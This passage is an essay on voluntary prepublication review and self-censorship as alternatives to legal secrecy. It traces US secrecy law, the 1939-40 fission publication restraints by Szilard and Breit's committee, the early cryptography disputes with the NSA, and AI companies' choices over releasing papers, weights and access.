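# Voluntary prepublication review and self-censorship as alternatives to compulsory secrecy, from nuclear physics to AI

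## Compulsory secrecy and its voluntary alternatives

In voluntary prepublication review, researchers show their work to a reviewer, often a government agency, before they publish it, with no legal duty to submit it or follow the reviewer's advice. In self-censorship, a researcher, journal or company decides on its own to withhold a result. The term is often pejorative, but the practice can be wise in some cases. Both lie between open publication and compulsory secrecy, which the law imposes with penalties for disclosure. Physicists tried voluntary restraint with nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, as did cryptographers in their own field from the late 1970s and influenza researchers in 2011 and 2012, and AI companies practise it now.

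In all these fields, the same published result can be useful to science and dangerous in some hands. In *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, a law review note on secret patents, Nestor (2026) quotes a British brigadier general who asked, after the Treaty of Versailles, how anyone could tell war explosives from commercial ones, since quarrymen and army engineers both use dynamite.

Publication is also irreversible, whereas a researcher who delays a paper can still publish it later if the fear proves groundless. The US government faces the same limit with its own secrets. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs classification, allows an agency to reclassify information it has declassified and released only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it.

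### Compulsory tools in US law

US law has four main tools for keeping technical information secret. Classification applies to information that the government owns or controls, the Atomic Energy Act to information on one subject, atomic energy, secrecy orders to patent applications, and export controls to the transfer of technical data to foreigners.

Classification mostly binds people with a tie to the government. Under the order, officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and only if they can describe the damage that disclosure could cause. They may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. Government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees who disclose classified information, even through negligence, face sanctions that include reprimand, dismissal, loss of access and any other penalty the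 law allows. A grantee who believes that a new result needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The order does not cover a scientist who takes no government money and holds no government information.

Nuclear weapons data is the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. According to the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), it covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes such data as "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment of its creation, even if an academic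 outside any federal programme creates it. It stays secret until the government decides that publication carries no undue risk.

Under the U.S. Code's section *Communication of Restricted Data*, anyone who holds the data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and discloses it with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Disclosing it with reason to believe that it will be used for either purpose can bring up to ten years. A court once used these rules to bar the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the article drew on public sources. Even though these rules are the strictest of the four tools, the injunction ended after a newspaper printed similar information.

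A secrecy order, issued under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, forbids an applicant to disclose the contents of a patent application. The Patent Office screens applications and shows the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* requires the Commissioner of Patents to impose the order and withhold the patent. Where the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency need only conclude that publication *might* do harm. The mildest orders restrict exports, and the strictest treat the application as a classified document. Each order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it repeatedly.

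The order binds the applicant and everyone else who knows of it. Wilful disclosure carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both, under the U.S. Code's section *Penalty*, and the applicant can also lose the patent. An applicant may ask the Patent Office to lift the order, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency for decision, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025). The applicant can still appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Act also provides a right to compensation, which a House committee called "more illusory than real" in a 1980 report quoted by Nestor. Two inventors who sought compensation from the US Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

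There were 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024, most of them binding government inventors or contractors. The yearly figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* add up to 674 new orders over the five years to 2024, of which 76 were imposed on private inventors. Those inventors get little warning, because the current list of sensitive topics is classified. The last edition the public can read, from 1971, includes inflatable boats and solar generators. Nestor argues that the orders may be unconstitutional prior restraints, meaning bans on speech before it occurs, but few inventors have made that argument in court.

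For research in general, the more important limit is that a secrecy order requires a patent application, so a scientist who publishes a paper without ever applying for a patent does not trigger the process. Export control laws instead cover technical publications and software outside the patent system, according to *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991).

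Export control laws require a licence to export listed items or technical data about them. The State Department administers the rules for military items, and the Commerce Department administers a separate set. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that officials had also applied the rules to open scientific meetings in the United States, reasoning that data accessible to foreigners might leave the country. Violators risk prosecution. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to a National Academy of Sciences report, describes a 1977 letter that warned the organisers of a cryptography symposium of this risk.

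A private laboratory that takes no government contract, files no patent application and handles no nuclear data is therefore subject only to the export rules. Congress could extend the other three tools, but the Academy's 1982 report concluded, according to the National Research Council's summary, that policies of "security through secrecy" would discourage scientific work and weaken American technology enough to damage security itself. Voluntary arrangements can restrain some publications without doing that harm across a whole field.

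### Voluntary arrangements, from least to most government involvement

In the simplest arrangement, one author or company decides to hold a result back. The decision needs no one else's consent and takes effect at once, but it doesn't bind anyone else. If a rival can reach the same result in a month, withholding it delays its release by only a month.

A group can try to close that gap by agreeing to withhold a result together. Such an agreement is fragile because it has to include everyone who could produce and publish the result. A single holdout who refuses to join can defeat it, and the others will then have kept silent for nothing. Success therefore depends heavily on the size of the field and on whether its members can find one another before anyone publishes.

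Authors or journals can also send papers to a committee, which recommends publishing them or holding them back, as an American committee did with fission papers from 1940. Because the committee sees work from many laboratories, it can notice when two papers that are harmless separately would be dangerous together. Its members usually know the science better than officials do, but they know less about what foreign governments are doing with it, and some may compete with the scientists whose papers they review.

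In the next arrangement, a government agency reads the work and gives advice. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government ones, began doing this for cryptography in the early 1980s, when it invited authors to send in manuscripts. Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or follow its advice. Such an agency may know why a paragraph is dangerous but be unable to tell the author because the reason is secret. The author has to decide how far to trust a reviewer who cannot show the evidence.

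The arrangement closest to outright compulsion makes review a condition of a grant or contract. Wallerstein reprints a clause that the National Science Foundation, a US funder of basic research, attached to a cryptography grant in December 1980. It required the grantee to let the foundation review potentially classifiable results and to delay publication during the review, provided that the review took no more than sixty days. Such review is voluntary in that researchers can decline the money, but once they accept it they are obliged to comply.

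This order ranks the arrangements by how much the government takes part, not by how much they restrict publication. A company acting alone may withhold a result permanently, while an agency may ask for a change to only one sentence.

### Questions for each case

Six questions bring out the differences between one arrangement and another:

- Who must agree before the restraint works?
- Who judges whether the result is dangerous?
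- How fast does the judgement come?
- What happens when the author and the reviewer disagree?
- What do authors get in return?
- What compulsion stands behind the request?

Britain's advisory notices to the press are a convenient first case because they form a standing system with published answers to nearly all of these questions. The Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Committee brings together officials from four government departments and seventeen media nominees, under a chairman from the Ministry of Defence. Five standing notices describe the kinds of information that editors should take care with. According to the committee's *How the system works*, the government cannot issue or amend a notice without the consent of the media members. The agreement therefore depends on those members, who come from bodies representing newspapers, broadcasters, and book and magazine publishers.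 The committee's membership list includes no social network or search company.

The judging falls to the committee's secretary, a civil servant who answers to both sides and whose selection involves the media's own chairman. He advises on how a general notice applies to a particular story and consults officials where he needs to. He has no authority to give rulings, and he may not advise on anything except national security. Speed is the system's great strength, since he or a deputy is on duty at all times. A newsroom can ring him about a story it plans to run, or officials can ask him to approach an editor, according to the committee's answer to the question *How does the DSMA-Notice Secretary know when his advice is needed?*

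Editors may reject the advice in whole or in part, and the notices do not apply to information that is already widely public. In *What powers do the DSMA-Notice Secretary/Committee have?*, the committee says they have none "except those of argument and persuasion". In return for cooperating, editors learn early and specifically where the danger lies. In *Why does the media follow a voluntary code*, the committee says editors cooperate because they want to run their stories without unwittingly putting lives at risk. This is the organiser's own account, but it is plausible because a newspaper can often drop a name or a location and keep the story. A scientific paper is harder to trim in this way when the dangerous detail is the finding itself.

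Editors can still face legal compulsion, though not from the committee. If an editor deliberately publishes damaging information, the secretary takes no further action, but a government department may start police or legal proceedings on its own account, as the committee acknowledges in *If an editor does publish/broadcast something which is damaging to national security*. An editor who rejects the advice breaks no rule of the system, but the system does not protect him from prosecution.

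### Papers, methods, weights and access

The older cases nearly always involved withholding a paper or a talk. AI companies can withhold at least four things, and a report that a company has "held back a model" may refer to more than one of them.

A reviewer can read a paper in a day or two and ask for cuts, and the authors can publish the rest. A training method is knowledge of how to build a model, such as an algorithm or a recipe for preparing data. That knowledge can spread through papers or through employees who change jobs, so it can still get out after a company stops publishing.

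Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run the model without understanding how it was built. Releasing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, is like publishing a paper in that the company cannot recall the copies.

A company that offers public access to a model keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send requests to the model. It can limit access to a few customers, switch off a feature, or withdraw the model altogether. These steps can't undo what users have already learned or done, but they let the company restrict future use, which is no longer possible once a paper is published.

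A company can sell access to a model while keeping its weights and method secret, or publish a detailed paper about a system that no outsider can use. A review of one kind of release may therefore miss the others. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with certain models before wider release. This pre-release review tests the model itself, so it can find dangerous abilities that no paper mentions, but it gives officials no occasion to read a paper that explains how to build the next such model.

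## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942: a failed pact and a working committee

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England after Hitler took power in Germany, first proposed voluntary secrecy in nuclear physics in 1935, more than three years before anyone discovered fission. In September 1933, according to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he saw that a chain reaction might be possible if some element gave off more than one neutron (an uncharged particle from the nucleus) for each one it absorbed. Each reaction would then trigger others, and the result might be a power source or a bomb.

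Szilard did not know which element, if any, would behave this way, but he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article by the historian Spencer Weart based on the physicists' letters and later interviews, Szilard then wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing an agreement among scientists. Those who obtained results in the dangerous area would share them only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

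Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about the idea. They thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money, and they found secrecy alien to science. Szilard had expected this response, and he wrote that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late.

### What was left to hide in 1939

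In Berlin at the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could break up uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained the result as fission, the splitting of the nucleus in two.

Nobody could have kept fission itself secret. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the laboratory notebook of John Dunning, a Columbia University physicist who confirmed the discovery in late January 1939. On 27 January he wrote that his group had agreed to keep it "rigorously quiet" because of what atomic energy could mean internationally. But Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi had announced fission at a conference in Washington the day before, and on 28 January the *Evening Star* ran a front-page story by a reporter who had dropped in on the meeting. Luis Alvarez, at Berkeley, learned of the discovery from a newspaper. By October physicists around the world had published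 almost a hundred articles on fission, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

Physicists did not yet know whether fission released new neutrons or, if so, how many. If each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction f of them split another nucleus, a chain reaction sustains itself only if ν × f is at least 1. Some neutrons always escape or are absorbed by other atoms, so f is well below 1. If each fission releases two neutrons, half of them must cause another fission, but if it releases three and a half, 29 per cent is enough. The true value for uranium is about 2.5, which requires 40 per cent.

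Measuring ν was hard because the experimenter had to bombard uranium with neutrons to cause fission, and then distinguish the few new neutrons from the many used in the bombardment. The work required a strong radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions. Weart found only two groups making this kind of measurement in early 1939, one at Columbia and one in Paris, although physicists assumed that laboratories everywhere were racing to do it. A pact on this narrow question was therefore more feasible than its members knew.

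### Letters and cables, February to April 1939

By then Szilard was in New York, without a job but working with the Columbia physicists. The most eminent was Fermi, who had left Italy because its race laws affected his wife. When Szilard asked him to keep fission work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and considered it a duty to publish. Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

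Szilard then approached Frédéric Joliot, the leading French nuclear physicist, partly because a secretary at Columbia had opened a telegram by mistake. Szilard learned that the telegram described experiments by Joliot as secret, and he guessed correctly that Joliot's group was working on fission. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Joliot that neutrons from fission might make a chain reaction possible, and perhaps extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject. He invited Joliot's opinion but asked for no commitment, and he presented the letter as background to a cable he might send some weeks later if his colleagues in New York agreed on anything.

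Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was trying to understand fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, had good reason to conclude that Fermi would publish as soon as he could. No cable came, and in mid-March *Nature* printed their first result, that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia groups had reached the same finding independently. They finished writing it up on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. On 19 March, Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would abide by the majority, and he asked the journal to delay printing.

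Then news of the French paper arrived. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons per fission, the quantity that mattered, was still unpublished. He also argued that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would eventually do the same, because they could read his results and he could not read theirs. Szilard overlooked the credit for the discovery that Joliot would gain by publishing alone. Fermi was unconvinced, and they referred the question to George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, who took some time to decide.

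Szilard's friends used the interval to recruit. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, cabled him a proposal. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, but the journals would delay printing until it was certain that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The proposal had a feature that Szilard's 1935 plan lacked. The date a journal received a paper would establish who had made the discovery first, so an author could stay silent and keep the credit.

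The plan won support elsewhere. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly agreed to back it, and they expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that a bomb was feasible and that anyone could hide important results from military experts. But he went along, and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cable him before publishing anything. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined, which mattered because nearly all important American physics papers passed through his office.

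### Why Joliot refused

The French cabled back around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They pointed to an American press report of 24 February about work by Richard Roberts of the Carnegie group. Szilard answered that Roberts's result was harmless. Roberts had seen delayed neutrons, a small number that emerge seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction by themselves. Joliot replied in his final cable that he had studied the question and favoured publishing at once.

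Weart gives a fuller explanation, based on the recollections of Joliot's team. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. He and his colleagues also thought that atomic bombs were many years away and that industrial power would come first. They needed money to develop it, which would be harder to raise if others published the discoveries before them. They did not believe that everyone would keep to a kind of pact nobody had tried before, promoted, as far as they knew, only by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. Even if everyone complied, they doubted that manuscripts passing among laboratories in four countries could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union.

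The press report probably mattered for another reason too. When the French result appeared, the same American news service wrongly described it as confirming what Roberts had already announced. If the French saw that release, as Weart thinks very likely, they had reason to believe that the secret was out in America and that they were losing credit for it.

In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of 1945, the physicist Henry Smyth wrote that Joliot refused "apparently" because the *Physical Review* had published a letter submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. He gave no other reason. Roberts's group published on delayed neutrons in that journal in 1939, so Smyth may well have had the same work in mind as Joliot's cable. His version makes the refusal a reaction to one slip in America. Judging by the French recollections,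 though, Joliot would have had good reasons to refuse without it.

Badash and colleagues judge the French more harshly, writing that they disregarded Szilard's plea. That is fair for the April paper but less fair for the March one, because Szilard had told them only that he might send a cable, and none had arrived when the French published it. Kowarski recalled that the French had assumed the idea had been abandoned.

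Joliot was the holdout. Pegram, who did not know how many others had agreed, decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia authors asked the *Physical Review* to publish their papers. The whole effort delayed at least one of those papers by about two weeks, from the journal's 1 April issue to its 15 April issue.

### What the French paper set off

On 7 April Joliot's team sent *Nature* a second paper, which estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The estimate was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was. *Nature* published the paper on 22 April, and within days physicists in several countries took it to their governments.

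In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk at Göttingen on a "uranium burner", and his superior, Georg Joos, wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. On 29 April, one week after the paper appeared, a conference convened by the ministry decided to secure all the uranium in the country. Abraham Esau, who headed the conference, banned the export of uranium compounds. Separately, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive. By the summer the German army had an office for nuclear research. Badash and colleagues report that no other power had a military office devoted wholly to the subject when war began.

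In Britain, George Thomson of Imperial College warned the government. On 26 April the minister for the co-ordination of defence asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the uranium they could from Belgium, whose mining company in the Congo was a main source. The company had only small stocks, but its president agreed to report any unusual interest in the metal. British officials then felt less urgency because the government's chief scientific adviser, Henry Tizard, did not believe that a bomb was feasible. In the Soviet Union, according to Weart, the paper "perhaps" prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Academy of Sciences about uranium.

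Weart judges that the pact came very close to succeeding and that it failed disastrously. The timing of the German letters supports his view that the failure was disastrous. It is more doubtful that the pact nearly succeeded, because German physicists were outside it and were thinking about the same problem. In June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin, published a review of fission research that included a calculation that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

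Still, the pact would have needed to last only five months in Europe, because scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission anyway once war broke out in September. It might have delayed the German programme by some months, but it could hardly have prevented it.

Individual judgement was no more reliable than the pact. In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, hesitated to publish a paper on critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. He published it after concluding that ordinary uranium was very unlikely to explode and that nobody would separate enough of its rare isotope, uranium-235, to make a bomb. It was sensible to consider whether the work could lead to a bomb, but the physics he relied on was wrong. The following spring he and Frisch calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would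 be enough, and they did not publish that result.

### Holding papers back one at a time, 1940

American physicists went on publishing after September 1939 because their country was neutral. That autumn, President Roosevelt appointed a small Advisory Committee on Uranium after receiving a letter from Albert Einstein that Szilard had helped write. Its chairman was Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard hoped the committee would take charge of secrecy as well as research.

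He also wrote to Briggs that a physicist who had not yet made a name should not have to give up publication without some compensation, a point the 1939 plan had neglected. He suggested supplementing the physicist's university salary, perhaps from a special fund. Weart presumes that Szilard was responding to objections from younger men at Columbia. The date-stamp in Weisskopf's plan protected a claim to priority, but a young physicist looking for a post needed a paper that other people could read. The committee was nearly inactive at this stage. At its meeting in late April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, attending as an observer, suggested only that the uranium scientists might impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

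Szilard had already begun voluntarily withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a short letter and then a long paper on chain reactions in uranium and carbon, which concluded that a reactor would very probably work. He asked the journal not to print them until he gave permission, citing the government's interest. The publications manager agreed to keep the letter in the office, and in April Tate accepted the paper, provided it was shortened somewhat. On 23 May Szilard wrote that Briggs had officially asked him to delay both manuscripts, and he warned Tate to expect more papers of this kind.

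In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons. The thesis was already in proof. Szilard had wanted compensation for authors like Anderson.

Fermi and Anderson had also been measuring how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones do, so a reactor that runs on ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a light material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Carbon was plentiful, and the Columbia measurement showed that it absorbed very few neutrons. When Szilard suggested withholding the figure, Fermi lost his temper. This time Pegram sided with Szilard and asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and Fermi did.

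"Atomic energy from U238" was the most dangerous paper. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent the manuscript to Szilard in late May 1940 and asked whether he should withhold it. He thought it too speculative to do harm, "but that is for someone else to say". Turner had worked out that uranium-238, the common isotope, would absorb neutrons in a reactor and change in steps into a new element, which he expected to be fissionable. The element was plutonium, and a plutonium bomb later destroyed Nagasaki. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official effort was under way, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

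But on 15 June the journal published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed neptunium, the first new element in the sequence Turner had predicted. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Personal persuasion could work only on authors who suspected that they had something to hide, and McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission.

### Breit's committee

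Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had been talking with Szilard and Eugene Wigner, another of the Hungarians. He proposed and set up an alternative, a committee in the National Research Council (an arm of the National Academy of Sciences) to review papers before publication.

Accounts differ on when Breit made his proposal. Smyth places it at a meeting of the council's Division of Physical Sciences in April 1940 and says the committee formed a little later that spring. Weart, who drew partly on Breit's own memory, places it around the beginning of June. The National Academies date the proposal to the spring and the formal committee to June. The simplest reconciliation is that Breit raised the idea in April and that the committee and his letters to editors followed in June. But Weart describes the meeting itself as part of the June events, so either his date for it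 or Smyth's is probably wrong. The later date for the working system explains how the Berkeley letter could still appear in mid-June.

Breit wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send him papers related to fission before printing them. In Smyth's account, an editor who was unsure whether to publish a paper sent Breit a copy, either directly or through Luther Eisenhart, who chaired the parent committee. Breit usually circulated it to the members of his subcommittee on uranium fission, collected their opinions, and told the editor the outcome. The members let some papers through as harmless and withheld others, which they circulated only to a limited number of scientists working on the subject.

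Breit told the editors that he expected eventually to publish the withheld papers, in a book or otherwise, each with its original date and an acknowledgement of the author's public spirit. This promise of later credit resembled Weisskopf's offer of 1939. It did less for young physicists than Szilard wanted, because it paid them nothing while they waited for publication.

The editors agreed, though some were surprised. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but physicists were now "essentially on a war basis". German troops were then chasing the remains of the French army. Weart writes that within a few weeks Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research.

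The war explains much of this, but the design had also changed since 1939. Weisskopf and Szilard had needed the consent of laboratories in four countries, each of which stood to lose if another published, while Breit needed the cooperation of only a few American editors. A physicist who disagreed would have had to find another journal, and nearly all the serious ones were cooperating. The system also no longer relied on authors to notice the danger in their own papers, although an editor still had to notice enough to ask.

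The review of fission papers had no legal force, but it was less separate from the government than Smyth and Weart suggest. Smyth calls the arrangement "purely voluntary", and Weart says that physicists ran it with no government participation. Breit's subcommittee consisted of himself, Jesse Beams, Pegram, Harold Urey, Wigner and Briggs, a federal official who chaired the government's uranium committee. In June 1940 Roosevelt placed the uranium committee under the new National Defense Research Committee, with Briggs, Pegram, Urey, Beams and Breit among its seven members. Five of the six people who decided which fission papers could appear were therefore also advising the government on which fission research to fund, so an author who refused their requests would have been turning down likely sponsors.

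### From fission to every field of war research

The parent committee covered all research of possible military interest. Eisenhart, who led it, was a mathematician, and its members included a bacteriologist, E. B. Fred, and a psychologist, E. G. Wever. Within a year of June 1940 the committee had secured the cooperation of 237 journals, according to the National Academies. A wartime item in TIME reported that the two parent bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications.

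In their accounts of the committee, neither Smyth nor Weart says how many papers it reviewed or withheld. Smyth says only that it was "very successful in preventing publication" and that scientists cooperated completely. The histories name few withheld papers, and most of those predate the committee. Before Breit's system was running, Szilard withheld his own work by choice, and Anderson, Fermi and Turner withheld theirs at a colleague's urging.

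Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues discovered plutonium at Berkeley in December 1940 and then submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details were not published until after the war, as the physicist Jeremy Bernstein recounts in *Secrets*. The same laboratory had published the first step towards plutonium only months before.

The number of papers that editors referred to the committee soon fell almost to nothing as physicists went to work for the government, on uranium or other war research. Columbia signed the first contract with the National Defense Research Committee in November 1940, for $40,000, and a year later there were sixteen approved uranium projects worth about $300,000 in all. The review arrangement still formally existed in June 1945, but it handled most of its papers in the first year or so, during the transition from open publication to a secret government project.

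Journals shrank as a result. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* went from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that was not secret. In 1942 the magazine noted that speakers at a meeting of the American Philosophical Society had said a great deal about archaeology and nothing about physics or chemistry.

### The carbon measurement and the German reactor

The strongest claim for the policy is that withholding the carbon figure diverted the German project. German physicists made their own measurement later in 1940, and in a January 1941 report Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen wrongly reported that carbon absorbed neutrons substantially. According to Weart, the Germans then abandoned carbon for heavy water, in which the rare isotope deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. He suggests that if Fermi and Anderson had published their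 figure, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, doubts that the mistaken measurement led Germany to choose heavy water over carbon. The Göttingen physicist Hanle reported in 1941 that impurities such as boron could account for carbon's apparent absorption, and that sufficiently pure carbon would work. According to Walker, German army officials knew this but chose heavy water because they expected getting it from Norway to cost less than purifying carbon on a large scale. If he is right, they had a correction to Bothe's error within months, and their economic choice later went badly.

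The French also chose heavy water, before there was a carbon figure to withhold. Joliot's team was working on uranium and heavy water while Szilard was still approaching American companies for very pure graphite. The missing figure therefore cannot be the whole reason that anyone preferred heavy water. A reliable published figure could still have changed minds in 1940 by showing that carbon was good enough to justify the cost of purifying it. Withholding it probably denied the Germans a useful shortcut, but the evidence does not show that it prevented them from building a reactor.

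Withholding results also misled allies. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 preferred heavy water, and the British followed their lead, regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. The two countries began to exchange some information that year, but neither could still rely on published papers to correct its mistakes.

Turner's idea was easier to reach independently than Seaborg's details, which came from experiments that needed the Berkeley accelerator. In July 1940 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the army that a reactor could turn uranium-238 into a new explosive element. In Britain, Cockcroft raised the possibility in a letter of December 1940, which Smyth mentions. Turner's silence therefore did little to delay others from reaching the idea.

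MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces Katja Grace's case study of Szilard, notes that people have cited him as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology and successfully acted to reduce its risk. His foresight is clear, and so is his success in keeping results out of print from 1940 onwards, but the effect of this on the German project is much less certain.

### What Flerov saw in the silence

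When scientists stop publishing, their silence can also reveal that they are working on something secret. The best-known case involves Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck. In early 1942, while stationed near Voronezh as an air force lieutenant, he went to the city's university library to see how foreign physicists had responded to his work. He found no response, and he saw that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

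David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, gives much the same account, and there is little reason to doubt that Flerov made the inference. The effect of his letter is less clear. Soviet spies had obtained British findings on a uranium bomb in the autumn of 1941, months before he wrote, so his letter was not the first warning to reach Moscow. By the time the Soviet government ordered nuclear research to resume in September 1942, it had better evidence than the absence of fission papers from journals.

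American physicists had drawn the same kind of conclusion about Germany. Badash and colleagues write that by the end of 1939 the Americans could see that the Germans appeared to be restricting articles on fission. Outsiders can easily notice when a field goes silent within a few months, though they would hardly notice if a reviewer withheld single papers from a busy field. Breit's committee could not have prevented this silence by letting more harmless papers through, because by 1942 most of the people who would have written them were working for the government.

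### Getting the papers back out

Smyth hoped in 1945 that at least part of the withheld work could appear after the war, so that its authors would receive proper credit. This could be slow even for Szilard, who had started the practice of withholding papers. In April 1946 he told Tate that he wanted to publish his long paper and was certain it held nothing secret, given what Smyth's report had already disclosed. But he did not think an author should have to make that decision, and he asked Tate how to obtain clearance. Tate suggested a lieutenant colonel at Oak Ridge, one of the bomb project's sites.

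Szilard then studied the official guide to declassification, itself secret, and again concluded that the paper could be published. He sent it to the army for checking and to the *Physical Review* in a shortened form with new notes. In July the editors objected to the revisions and said they would print only the original version. By 12 August, days after the Atomic Energy Act had made nuclear secrecy compulsory, Szilard had a letter from the army asking him not to publish yet. It mentioned, among other things, objections by the US Patent Office, which he said he did not understand. Six and a half years earlier, when he asked the journal to hold the paper, he had needed nobody's permission to release it.

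## Cryptography, 1977 to 1981: how the voluntary review was designed

Until the 1970s few Americans outside government did research on codes, so the government had little reason to ask anyone to withhold it. The NSA dominated both cryptography (designing codes) and cryptanalysis (breaking them). University researchers took up the subject as businesses began to store and send valuable information by computer.

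In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, of Stanford University, published "New Directions in Cryptography". In older systems the sender and the recipient had to share a secret key in advance. Diffie and Hellman proposed using two related keys, one to encrypt a message and another to decrypt it, so that the recipient could publish the first and keep the second secret. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then devised a working system of this kind, known as RSA. After *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report (Corrigan-Gibbs 2014). The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material but, according to an internal agency history that became public in 2009, still regarded their technique as classified.

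### Two views of national security

The NSA had three main fears. A foreign government might learn from published work that its codes were weak, and change them. It might adopt new codes that the NSA could not break. Or an American academic might publish a principle that the US government's own codes relied on, which would help others attack them. Code machines stayed in use for decades. Wallerstein writes that some equipment in service in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing machines to last until 2030. A theoretical advance could therefore endanger equipment that the agency could not replace quickly.

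Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in July 1977, told a House subcommittee in March 1980 that none of the ideas published so far were new to the government. He said his staff knew where their own thinking had led, and they worried about where the same bright minds outside the agency might arrive in ten years. He also saw that it was difficult to warn researchers off a topic, since the government could hardly explain that it had already done the work if the work was classified. Hellman had run into this problem when he asked NSA staff which areas of research to avoid and they would not tell him.

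The researchers thought weak codes were a danger too. In a 1977 memo, Hellman conceded that secrecy about codes had served the Allies well in the war, but he argued that a commercial need had arisen since the 1940s. Poor commercial codes would leave companies open to theft and citizens to surveillance, which he called an internal threat to national security. By 1982, American banks were moving about $400 billion a day by computer, according to Pierce's 1984 law review note, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*.

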